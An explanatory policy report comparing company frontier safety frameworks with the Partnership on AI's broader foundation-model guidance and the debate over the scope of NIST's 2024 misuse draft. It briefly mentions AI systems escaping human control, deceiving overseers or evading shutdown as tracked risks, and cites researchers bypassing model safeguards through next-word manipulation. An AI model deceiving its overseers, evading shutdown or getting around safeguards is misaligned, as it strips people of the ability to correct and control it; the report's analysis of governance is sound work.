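# Civil-society and multistakeholder proposals for broader foundation-model risk lists, and why frontier safety frameworks stayed narrower

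## Background: safety frameworks, and the bodies that propose risk lists

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very large datasets and can serve many uses, including in products that other companies build on it. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. One model may draft letters, write software and explain organic chemistry, so its developer cannot foresee every use or every harm that could follow.

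Since 2023, AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which state the severe risks a company tracks, the level of model ability at which it must act, and the safeguards that then apply. Most of these frameworks concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. Over the same period, rights groups, research institutes and mixed bodies that include companies have drawn up longer lists of harms for developers to watch for. These include weapons and cyberattacks, but also discrimination, effects on workers, surveillance and environmental harm.

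### How a framework works

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a framework as a corporate policy that outlines how the company manages risk and justifies the claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023. No company had published such a framework before, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Twelve had done so by December 2025, by the count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

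The companies' frameworks use different terms but have much the same components, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents in a convenient order. OpenAI first identifies which abilities of an advanced model could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability that also passes several further tests becomes a tracked category. The April 2025 version has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to accelerate AI research.

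For each category, OpenAI then writes a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm and by what steps. In one biological threat model, a person with only basic technical training uses a model's help to create a known biological weapon. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of ability that requires extra safeguards. A model crosses the "High" biological threshold if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It crosses the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can work with laboratory equipment to produce a biological threat from start to finish without a human.

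OpenAI tests its models during development and before deployment, and tries to elicit their full capabilities, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look safe. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical threshold, safeguards are also required during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

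OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes these steps in use. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. It tightened security, monitored every agentic use of the model, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls, while other work on Astra continued. OpenAI did this because cybersecurity was one of its tracked categories. If testers had instead found that Astra screened job applicants unfairly, the framework would not have required a pause.

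If a developer leaves a harm out of its framework, that harm gets no threat model or threshold, and no test result about it can hold up a release under the framework. The developer may still address the harm by other means. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below the severe level, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers readers to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

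Including a risk in a framework also does not guarantee a delay. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. At OpenAI, company leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the process. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally because, if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. Tracking a risk therefore commits Anthropic to less than it did in 2023, though the company still plans safeguards and publishes risk reports.

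GovAI notes that companies' frontier safety frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The choice of which risks to include has therefore come to matter more, because legislators who borrow a framework's structure may also borrow its list of risks.

METR's comparison shows roughly how narrow the lists were at the end of 2025. Every framework except that of the Canadian developer Cohere covered biological or chemical weapons. Only two mentioned discrimination. Cohere's refers to outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and that of the chipmaker NVIDIA refers to unlawful discrimination at scale. METR's summary has no entry for labour effects, surveillance or environmental harm for any of the twelve companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review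 with advisers from more than 30 countries, also note that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis. After consultation, they narrowed their own scope too, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had included, but keeping effects on the labour market.

### The bodies outside the companies

A multistakeholder body is an organisation whose members come from companies, civil society and academia and work together to produce the guidance it issues. It is easily confused with other kinds of organisation and with government consultations. An advocacy group, such as the digital-rights organisation Access Now, settles its own position and campaigns for it without needing companies to agree. An industry association, such as the Frontier Model Forum, represents firms. A standards body, such as the International Organization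 for Standardization, publishes requirements precise enough for an auditor to check a company against them. A government consultation is a procedure without members, in which a public body publishes a draft or a question, anyone may reply, and the public body decides what to keep.

The Partnership on AI is the multistakeholder body that matters most here. Its *Transparency and Governance* page credits its origin to a coalition of technology companies, civil-society organisations and academic institutions, with early multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, while Roman (2017), in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*, called it "industry-led". According to Roman, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Google formed the partnership in autumn 2016, Apple joined early in 2017, and nearly two dozen more members, including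 companies and non-governmental groups, joined that May. Roman was writing within a year of these events, and the first companies do seem to have been involved before the non-governmental groups.

The Partnership on AI's membership has since become much more mixed. Its *Annual Report 24* (2025) reports 128 partners in 16 countries. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the free-expression group Article 19, UNICEF and the Oxford Internet Institute alongside Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of the twelve companies on METR's list of those with safety frameworks are partners (Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), while Anthropic, NVIDIA and xAI are among the seven that are not.

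Companies supplied 53 per cent of the Partnership's revenue in the 2025 report and philanthropy 47 per cent. Total revenue was modest, at about $9.0 million for 2024, according to *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, an entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings. Several rules limit donors' influence. Primary corporate funding is not earmarked for particular projects, and company and non-profit representatives hold equal numbers of board seats. Directors do not decide the findings of individual projects, but they approve the overall research strategy and every new member, so companies hold half the seats on the body that sets the Partnership's agenda. Donors can also decline to renew their contributions.

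The Partnership on AI (2023) developed its guidance on foundation models over about a year of meetings and workshops. From April 2023 its staff consulted people affiliated with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and with research bodies such as The Alan Turing Institute and The Future Society. It released the guidance in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI safety summit, and took public comments until mid-January. A developer enters the model type and release type on a website and gets baseline and recommended practices, which cover societal harms as well as malicious use.

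"Agreed" describes this process only loosely. The Partnership says that its partners contribute collectively but never individually dictate, and that it makes its own determinations. A company named among those consulted may therefore not have endorsed every line. Some companies did praise the document publicly. Joelle Pineau of Meta, who was also vice-chair of the Partnership's board, called it one of the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind.

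The Partnership on AI cannot make developers comply with its guidance. It presented the guidance as guidelines for "voluntary action", and *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* says that it aims to complement regulation. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on one of the Partnership's steering committees, took a similar view at the launch. She called the guidance a critical contribution, particularly for models that do not yet have a use that clearly triggers regulation, and said that the documented harms of automated systems urgently needed updated regulation.

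### Can a body with company members speak for civil society?

Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after deciding that the Partnership could not speak for it. The group had joined about a year earlier with reservations on record. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it described ethical principles as only a first step and said binding safeguards had to follow.

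Access Now gave three reasons in its letter. It saw an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" inside the Partnership. It had not found that membership changed the companies' attitude or led them to consult civil society systematically. And the members' views differed so radically that their joint outputs were of little use to Access Now, which wanted red lines, including an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance.

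Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She argued that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in its deepfake detection challenge. She thought its work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies internally, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect and would not take a stance on every question.

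The plea for time was reasonable in 2020. The evidence of influence was weak because outsiders could not check a claim about unnamed companies. On facial recognition, the two sides did not fully address each other's arguments. A body whose members included both the ACLU, which campaigned for bans, and Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology, was never likely to call for prohibition. But it had taken a firm position against using algorithms to assess defendants before trial. It is hard to know from two cases whether its founders' commercial interests explain the difference.

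Other rights groups stayed, and the 2025 list includes the ACLU, Article 19 and the research institute Data & Society. It does not include Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which VentureBeat counted as members in 2020. Their absence isn't evidence that they left in protest, since memberships lapse for many reasons.

The Partnership on AI sometimes places itself within civil society, as when it received $500,000 from a philanthropic fund in May 2026 and described itself as one of the "civil society organizations" to benefit (Partnership on AI, 2026). Its nonprofit status gives it some claim to the label, but it has much less claim to represent civil society, because a rights group's demands reach its published guidance only after discussion with the firms they would bind. Its risk list is therefore best read as roughly what companies and their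 critics could both accept. If a societal harm is on the list, the companies that took part at least did not keep it off, but readers can infer little about what civil society wants from the absence of a ban.

The Global Network Initiative has had the same trouble. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) announced its departure, it described the Initiative as a collaborative project of human rights groups, companies, investors and academics. The EFF blamed US government policies for weakening such efforts, but still thought the Initiative could play an important role. The NYU Center for Business and Human Rights later withdrew too (Labowitz and Posner, 2016).

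On AI, the Initiative has found one way around this difficulty, which is to convene people who then speak for themselves. It and a research centre in Delhi lead a project that issued an open letter in October 2026 calling for rights-centred AI governance. The 84 signatories were academics, civil-society organisations and technical experts, most of them from outside the rich countries of the West. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the letter with three others from the same year, including one signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Pielemeier, who directs the Initiative, found that few people had signed more than one letter, and complained of a "critical lack of stakeholder coordination". An advocacy group would also struggle to speak for all of civil society.

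By October 2023, the Partnership had consulted several leading developers and published guidance that covered societal harms. Most of those developers did not yet have a safety framework, and the frameworks they later wrote were narrower than the guidance.

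## The Partnership on AI's guidance: which harms it names and how it sorts them

The Partnership on AI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment consists mainly of 22 guidelines for organisations that train foundation models and a figure that plots 16 risks. Madhulika Srikumar, who led the Partnership's AI safety work, also led the drafting. A steering committee began discussing the subject in 2022, and the Partnership and IBM opened the formal process with a workshop in April 2023. The Partnership counts more than 40 participating institutions and names 15 working group members.

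Eight of the working group's fifteen members came from companies: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two worked for the Partnership, and five came from research and policy institutes, including GovAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. No union, consumer group or rights group was represented in the working group, although Bhandari of the ACLU sat on the steering committee.

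This membership makes it unlikely that the companies' frameworks were narrower because nobody there had thought about the wider harms. Staff from several of the companies helped write guidance that covers discrimination, surveillance and environmental damage, though they may not have written their employers' frameworks.

Partnership on AI deliberately made the guidance broad. In the launch statement, Srikumar said the guidance bridged AI scientists' and AI ethicists' different outlooks on risk. That is why one document covers both help with bioweapons and the pay of people who label training data.

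### The 22 guidelines and when they apply

Five guidelines concern research and development. Developers should look for new kinds of risk, build and test in small steps, protect the model against leaks and unauthorised access, and set up internal oversight. Before development begins, they should also write a "pre-systems card" describing the planned training data, tests and safety evaluations.

Six guidelines cover the period before release. Under them, a developer evaluates the model internally, gives outside researchers access to evaluate it too, and commissions red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its failures. The developer also reports the model's "key ingredients", such as its computing power and training data, documents the model for companies that build on it, and adds safeguards against unsafe use. Four more apply after release and cover monitoring, incident reports,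 the retirement of models, and regular transparency reports. The last seven come under the heading "societal impact" and apply throughout a model's life.

Baseline practices are the Partnership's suggested minimum, and recommended practices go further. The number of guidelines that apply depends on the model and the release. The Partnership distinguishes three types of model. Specialised models do one narrow job, such as generating music. Advanced models include chatbots, image generators and some scientific models. Frontier models go well beyond the current state of the art, use far more computing power than usual, show new abilities to teach themselves, or can act directly in the world.

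There are also four types of release. A closed model stays inside the company, a research release demonstrates an idea, and a restricted model runs on a service that the developer controls. An open model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are available for anyone to download. The Partnership's website gives these numbers of guidelines for the twelve combinations:

| Model type | Closed | Research | Restricted | Open |
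|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Advanced | 5 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Frontier | 8 | 13 | 22 | No checklist |

The Partnership describes the guidance as scaling up with a model's capability and availability. The numbers fit this description for capability but only partly for availability, since they rise sharply between internal use and public release but barely change between restricted and open release. The Partnership gives no checklist for open frontier models. It advises developers to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access, and says open release may become viable once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. This is arguably stricter than any checklist, but a developer that releases a model openly against this advice gets no further help from the guidance and cannot take the weights back.

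The line between advanced and frontier models also greatly affects how the guidance covers societal harms. In 2023 the Partnership's website gave GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Llama as examples of advanced models, and its only example of a frontier model was "extremely large multimodal models". The guideline on labour-market risk applies only to frontier models under restricted release, so it covered none of those five products.

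Another problem is that part of the frontier definition is relative to the state of the art. A model could drop out of the category when competitors catch up, even though far more employers might be using it by then. The criterion about acting directly in the world does not change as competitors improve, and the Partnership tells developers to choose the higher category when a model fits more than one. Current models that run commands and operate software would therefore probably count as frontier models, and their developers would need to assess labour-market risk.

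### What the societal guidelines ask of a developer

The November 2024 edition of the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* has 22 guidelines, all of which appear in its checklist for frontier models under restricted release. Of the seven on societal impact, only the one on sourcing labour applies to every combination of model and release type that has a checklist. It mainly concerns data enrichment, the work of labelling data and checking a model's outputs. Under this guideline, developers should pay these workers above the local living wage or use contractors that do, give them clear instructions, let them opt out of tasks, and provide a simple way to report problems. The recommended practices also include running a pilot before each project, surveying workers, and disclosing when a new kind of labour, such as red-teaming, enters the supply chain. An auditor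 with access to contracts and payroll could check most of this, but could not check most of what the other six cover.

Human rights due diligence means finding out in advance how a company's activities could harm people's rights, and then acting on the findings. The Partnership asks developers to have a process for assessing these impacts before deployment, in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and with attention to vulnerable communities. It recommends publishing the results but does not include that in the baseline. None of the 22 guidelines mentions surveillance, although the figure of risks includes it, so a developer would have to identify it through its human rights assessment or its general scan for new risks.

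The guideline on feedback sets a baseline that model developers provide a clear feedback channel for application developers, consumers and other direct users. Seeking feedback from people the model affects indirectly is a recommended practice. If an employer uses a chatbot to screen job applicants, the employer is the user, so the model developer can meet the baseline without hearing from any applicants.

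Under the guideline on third-party inspection, developers should be open enough about their models and datasets for academics and civil-society groups to audit them. They should also help auditors develop methods for particular uses, since tests of the underlying model may miss harms that arise only in context. The Partnership concedes that robust third-party auditing is still an open problem. Oddly, inspection is a baseline practice for frontier models and for specialised models under restricted release, but only a recommended one for advanced models, the category that contained ChatGPT and Claude. The Partnership does not explain why these chatbots should need less outside inspection than specialised models such as music generators.

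The guidance asks developers to measure and report energy use, carbon emissions and other environmental impacts. Considering these impacts in decisions about model development is again a recommended practice. The guideline on synthetic content asks developers to make AI-generated media identifiable, using both notices that people can see or hear and signals embedded in the content. It also asks them to test how easily someone could tamper with these markers and to explain why they chose their method.

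The remaining guideline, on labour-market risk, most resembles a frontier safety framework in its method. A developer consults experts and affected communities, sets a threshold for severe risk, assesses the model's likely effects, shares the findings and methods, and reviews the threshold as the technology changes. But crossing the threshold leads only to disclosure, whereas in OpenAI's framework it leads to required safeguards. The Partnership also doesn't propose a number, such as a share of jobs in an occupation, so each developer would set its own threshold.

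None of the seven would delay a release by itself, but the earlier guidelines could. Under them, internal evaluation includes tests for fairness, developers should adapt their deployment plans to the results, and their oversight bodies should define when the company ought not to release a model. A developer that took these guidelines seriously could withhold a model because it discriminates. It could also reduce the bias somewhat, document the result, release the model and still claim to have followed the guidance.

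### The sixteen risks

The figure covers more specific harms than the guidelines do. Partnership on AI sorts the figure's entries into three groups: malicious uses, which are intentional misuse or weaponisation of a model; societal risks, which are potential harms to society, communities and groups; and "other", for the rest.

Going by the definitions alone, the sixteen entries would fall roughly into three groups, though the text accompanying the figure does not argue for individual placements. Five involve someone who intends harm: instructions or other help for malicious activities, with bioweapons as the example; the automation of crimes such as cyberattacks; impersonation or fraud; disinformation; and non-consensual imagery. Seven are harms to communities or groups: bias and discrimination, toxicity and hate speech, labour impacts, the treatment of data enrichment workers, environmental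 impacts, automated surveillance, and effects on data privacy. The other four are mostly technical weaknesses: hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact; poor robustness; vulnerabilities such as poisoned training data; and users' tendency to treat a model as human or rely on it too much.

Some of these harms could fit in another group. Surveillance is a harm to society, but a government that uses a model to track dissidents is also misusing it on purpose. Disinformation can come from a propagandist or from a user who passes on a model's mistake in good faith. The guidance sorts harms partly by their cause and partly by their victims, so its groups inevitably overlap.

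The figure also places each risk on two axes, one from model risk to application risk and the other from known to speculative. Model risks come from the foundation model itself, and the Partnership's examples include biases in training data and vulnerability to attack. Application risks arise when people use the model or build products on it. Known risks are reasonably well understood from evidence, research or experience with similar systems. Speculative risks are uncertain or hypothetical, and are often harder to quantify or reduce.

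### Hard cases for the two axes

Labour displacement seems better classed as an application risk, since the harm depends on how employers use the model. But the Partnership's definition of model risk also covers other negative impacts that model providers can address, and its guideline makes the provider responsible for assessing labour-market risk. The website also extends the guidelines to the providers' own interfaces, such as chatbots. A company that trains a model and sells it directly to employers as an assistant is both the model provider and the application developer. The application-risk label is therefore a poor guide to who is responsible, because the company that trained the model may be the first to know what work it can do.

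Bias is similarly hard to sort. The Partnership lists biases in the training data under model risk and biased outputs under application risk, but these are often the same fault at two stages. A model that learned to associate surgeons with men may do little harm in a poetry app and much more in a recruitment tool. Its developer can test for the association before release, but only the recruiter can see who doesn't get an interview.

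The Partnership's definition of application risk covers malicious uses, which would include help with a biological weapon. A user could get that help from the developer's own chatbot, with no downstream company involved. Frontier safety frameworks therefore treat such help as an ability of the model that the developer must test for. The Partnership also asks developers to address some application risks through safeguards and documentation.

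The line between known and speculative risks is hard to apply because the guidance leaves unclear whether study alone can make a risk known. It defines a speculative risk as one that people have not "observed repeatedly or thoroughly studied". If study is enough, laboratory tests and expert review could make help with bioweapons a known risk without an attack. If repeated observation is necessary, the risk would remain speculative until there had been several attacks, which would be strange for a document about prevention. The definition of known risks favours the first reading because it accepts research as a basis alongside experience.

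The Partnership has not set out a procedure for moving a risk from one side to the other. It wrote in 2023 that the risk landscape would evolve with the technology and with input from stakeholders, and its own view of some risks has changed. Its *Moving from Theory to Action in AI Risk Management* describes AI risks as having shifted from ill-defined to "very real and very present". The examples include AI that discovers security vulnerabilities in operating systems and the growing use of AI in recruitment.

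Reclassifying a risk would change little in practice, because a developer's duties depend on the type of model and release, and no guideline takes effect when a speculative risk becomes known. Developers therefore do not have to argue about evidence, but they also cannot use the figure to set priorities. Hallucination and bioweapons get one entry each, and the Partnership does not rank the sixteen entries by severity or likelihood. A company with a limited testing budget would have to rank them itself.

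The figure has no entry for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes or resists human direction, or for AI that accelerates AI research. The frontier guidelines touch on both subjects indirectly. In them, the Partnership advises developers to scan for "dangerous capabilities", with persuasion as the only example, and to consider what could happen when a model works in combination with others. It also recommends a safety case, a written explanation of why a model is safe enough to develop. But the guidelines do not recommend testing whether a model would deceive its overseers or evade shutdown.

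The Partnership may not have left out this risk because it thinks it unimportant, since it says that the illustration does not cover every risk. But the omission affects how far the guidance could replace a company's framework. The Partnership's list covers far more harms to society than the frameworks do, but it covers less of what AI systems might do on their own and lacks thresholds for when a developer should stop.

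### The 2024 expansion

The Partnership expected to publish a revision in spring 2024, but it published a report in July and new checklists in November. According to its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, commenters had stressed that responsibility for safety extends beyond the companies that train models. The Partnership therefore concentrated on the other organisations involved, particularly those that handle open models.

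*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) draws on a workshop that the Partnership and GitHub, the software-hosting company, held in April 2024. It maps nine kinds of actor, from suppliers of computing power to end users, and sets out 15 measures for four of them: the providers that train models, the adapters that modify them, the services that host them, and the developers who build applications. Ten of the measures are meant to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it.

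This map handles the hard cases better than the model and application axis did, because it gives each actor its own task and no one has to decide whether a harm belongs to the model or the application. Srikumar and colleagues use non-consensual intimate imagery as an example. The model's provider can screen its training data, and both providers and adapters can build in filters. A hosting service can remove models tailored to produce such images. Application developers can add detection and user reporting, and social media platforms can limit the spread of any images that get through.

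The report also describes the weaknesses of these measures. Users can fine-tune an open model, or train it further on new data, and this may remove its safeguards. Licences that prohibit harmful uses are hard to enforce and may drive users towards models with fewer restrictions. Developers have no robust way to watermark text. Once the weights are public, a developer cannot shut down the systems that others have built with them. In July 2024, two months after the companies at Seoul had promised frameworks with thresholds as a central part, Srikumar and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet set out the risk thresholds that might weigh against an open release.

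In November the Partnership on AI turned the 15 measures into a checklist for advanced open models. The checklist covers more actors than the 2023 guidance but fewer harms. The website's guidance for the same kind of model and release includes six of the seven societal guidelines. The new checklist keeps the disclosure of synthetic content and parts of the guidelines on feedback and outside inspection. In it, the Partnership also asks developers to look for bias in training data. But the checklist omits human rights due diligence, environmental reporting and the fair treatment of data workers.

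Nothing suggests that the Partnership decided these harms had become less serious. The workshop was looking for safeguards for open models, so participants probably thought of things that can go wrong after someone downloads one. An annotator's wages and the electricity used in training are the same whether or not the weights become public. But a developer that downloads the checklist and never visits the website will get a list focused much more on misuse and product safety. The Partnership narrowed this list itself, so company frameworks don't explain the change.

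The checklist for closed frontier models shows a similar gap. It has eight guidelines, and only labour sourcing and environmental disclosure remain from the seven societal guidelines. In 2023, the Partnership on AI defined closed development as covering models that never leave the laboratory, for which these omissions would be reasonable. In 2024, it described the checklist as being for models that companies integrate directly into products without releasing them separately. It expected this practice to become more common and compared it to recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Such a product could reach millions of people, yet the checklist has no guideline on monitoring deployed models or on human rights. It mentions feedback from affected users only as a recommended practice while developers build and test the model in stages.

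The closed frontier checklist also lost the pre-systems card. On the website, the text about the card appears under that checklist's security heading, apparently by mistake. The 2024 version has the proper security practices there but does not restore the card elsewhere, so the recommendation to write a safety case is lost too. This loss matters because the companies' frameworks are most concerned with these powerful models.

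The Partnership on AI changed very little in its guidance for frontier models under restricted release. It kept all 22 guidelines, left the 2023 wording of the seven on societal impact unchanged, and added the term "agentic AI" to its description of models that act in the world.

### Evidence that anyone uses it

There is little public evidence that companies apply the guidance. In 2023 the Partnership planned to convene a group that would put the guidance into practice and publish case examples or analysis every year. As of 2026, Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the project's publications page, lists six items, the newest dated 26 November 2024. None of the titles refers to a company's experience with the guidance, and the page lists no later revision.

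The Partnership's work has received more attention in other guidance. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), from a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, cites the Partnership's work on responsible deployment. This is not very independent evidence of influence, because Anthony Barrett of the same centre belonged to the Partnership's working group, and the Partnership's checklists refer developers to a draft of the Berkeley profile for help with security. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists the guidance, so people can find it there, but a listing doesn't show that they use it.

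The Partnership has used the guidance in its dealings with governments. Partnership on AI's *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a reply to a US government consultation, uses the guidance's terms for types of release. The Partnership also hoped to inform the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It offered the drafters three lessons from its own process: revise the guidance regularly, tailor it to the model and the release, and cover more than the model's original developer. None of these lessons concerns which harms to include.

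The lack of case studies does not prove that companies ignored the guidance. Eight of them had staff in the working group, and some may follow many of the practices without mentioning the Partnership. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether the guidance had changed anything, because a company might commission red-teaming or publish a model's limitations for other reasons. Outsiders would find the societal guidelines especially hard to check because, as the Partnership has observed, policymakers, civil society and academics have limited visibility into how people use these models and with what effects.

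## What counts as misuse: the dispute over the US draft guidance of 2024

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also drew on the Partnership on AI's work, but it chose a much shorter list of harms. In July 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, released *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), draft guidance for companies that train foundation models. The draft cited the Partnership's report on open models for the point that organisations other than the developer also have a role in preventing misuse, but it covered only deliberate misuse.

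The draft guidance is numbered NIST AI 800-1. "Dual-use" refers to models that have ordinary uses but could also cause serious damage. More than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society submitted comments by the 9 September 2024 deadline. Some disagreed with the institute about whether discrimination can be a form of misuse.

### The July 2024 draft

The institute defined misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm. Its examples were helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling cyberattacks, aiding "deception and obfuscation", and generating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery of real people.

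For each significant misuse, a developer would write a threat profile stating who might misuse the model, which of its abilities they would use, and what they would do with them. The developer would then decide what level of risk was unacceptable, test the model, and release it only after bringing the risk below that level. The companies' frontier safety frameworks use a similar method, and the institute cited those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic in its advice on listing threats. The guidance was voluntary, but a developer that followed it would spend far more effort on the harms it covered than on other harms.

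The institute explicitly left out bias, discrimination and hallucination. It called them important and told developers to manage them under other guidance: the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and the Generative AI Profile, a supplement to that framework. It also left out accidents that endanger public safety.

Part of this scope came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order defined a dual-use foundation model by its ability to perform tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. It gave weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as examples. The institute also included intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which are not among those examples, so it had some freedom to decide which harms to cover.

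### The submission from CDT and Data & Society

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil rights and civil liberties nonprofit, and the research organisation Data & Society submitted a joint response to the draft in September 2024, six months after civil-society groups wrote to the US Commerce Secretary. Both belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside organisations. They asked the institute to cover bias, discrimination and hallucination in the guidance. They also wanted developers to consult social scientists, advocacy groups and the people misuse is likely to target.

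Their argument is roughly this. People can misuse a model to discriminate. The misuses the draft does cover harm some groups more than others, and safeguards against those misuses can harm the same groups again. By leaving out discrimination, the institute implies to developers that it matters less. The institute should therefore widen the list, and developers should consult the groups affected. Each premise has some merit, but only some of them support a longer list.

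### Can discrimination be misuse?

The institute's own definition of misuse plainly covers using a model to harass members of a minority or to find pretexts for refusing them loans, because in both cases a person deliberately misuses the model to cause harm.

CDT and Data & Society offered two main pieces of evidence. First, researchers had bypassed models' safeguards by manipulating how the models select their next words, and could then get a response to a request for a video game that rewards violence against minorities. Second, Russia had used social media to exploit social divisions before the 2016 US election.

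Neither example shows how much difference a foundation model makes. The experiment shows that safeguards can fail, but a bigot could design such a game without help, and the Russian campaign took place before today's models existed. The same objection would apply to some of the institute's own examples, such as fake intimate images, which people made long before AI image generators.

A better reason to leave out deliberate discrimination is that the draft concerned serious harm to public safety, which one racist video game does not threaten. But the draft included fake nudes, and one of those does not threaten public safety either. If such images count because many of them together do serious harm, a campaign of model-written abuse against a minority might count too. The institute did not explain why the imagery met its standard, so it is hard to tell whether the abuse would.

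Even so, this premise supports only part of what CDT and Data & Society asked for. Much of the worry about AI and discrimination concerns systems that treat groups differently without anyone intending it, such as a recruitment tool that has learned from a company's past hiring. In their submission, the two organisations cited the "well-documented impact" of AI models on marginalised communities and predicted that bias, discrimination and false information would be at least as prevalent as other types of misuse. They did not distinguish deliberate from unintended discrimination, and only the deliberate kind is misuse. To cover both, the institute would have had to extend the guidance beyond misuse.

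Hallucination fits even less well as a kind of misuse. CDT and Data & Society were thinking of people who spread convincing hallucinations on purpose, but someone who wants to spread falsehoods can ask a model to write them. The harm is then disinformation, which the institute may already have covered under "deception and obfuscation". The institute did not make clear whose deception it meant, and the executive order uses the same words to describe how a model might permit the evasion of human control.

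The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) also wanted the institute to cover bias, but for a different reason. It pointed out that attackers can exploit a model's biases to reconstruct its training data, or introduce new biases to change its outputs. It suggested that such an attack on models used in financial services could destabilise markets.

EPIC's cases fit the draft well, because each involves an attacker and some threaten security or the economy. But they are mostly about bias in the statistical sense, a systematic skew in outputs. A bank could protect its model against every such attack and still turn people down because of their race. EPIC therefore made a good case for its request to add these attacks to developers' threat profiles, and a weaker one for adding discrimination.

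### Unequal harm, from misuse and from safeguards

CDT and Data & Society were right that the misuses in the draft don't affect everyone equally. They noted that non-consensual intimate imagery disproportionately targets women and LGBTQ+ people, and that different kinds of phishing, in which fraudsters trick people into giving away information, target different age groups. Their headline figure, an estimate that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online contain non-consensual intimate depictions, was less helpful because it doesn't include any information about who the victims are.

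Developers need to know who a misuse harms in order to prevent it. Staff who have never spoken to anyone who helps abuse victims might test whether a model will undress celebrities but overlook the man who uses it on a few photographs of his former partner. But the draft already covered intimate imagery and cyberattacks. The unequal harm is a reason to consult people who work with the victims of these misuses, and the institute could have recommended that without adding new misuses to the draft.

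The same is largely true of their advice on red teams. They suggested including advocates against gender violence in tests for intimate imagery, and public health experts in tests for biological weapons. They warned that a team made up only of specialists in making pathogens more dangerous might not think of someone using the model to spread disinformation about an outbreak. Wider consultation could help a developer find a threat it had missed, though the threat in this example still comes from a malicious user.

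The point about safeguards is the best argument for covering bias in the document. CDT and Data & Society cited research showing that automated data filters often disproportionately remove images of LGBTQ+ people. If tools for detecting intimate imagery also work badly on these images, they could fail some of the people most at risk. The institute suggested filtering known abusive and intimate images out of training data, so a developer could cause this kind of harm by following the guidance.

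The harm would be unintended, so it would not be misuse, but it would be a side effect of preventing misuse. The institute had already warned that safeguards may involve trade-offs with cost, transparency, research and user privacy. It could have added fairness to those trade-offs and recommended that developers check their safeguards for unequal effects, without expanding its list of misuses.

### What an omission implies

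CDT and Data & Society also argued that leaving bias out could signal to developers that they should care less about misuse that mainly harms marginalised groups. They gave no evidence that companies would react this way. The institute also called the excluded risks important and told developers to manage them, which makes that reaction less likely.

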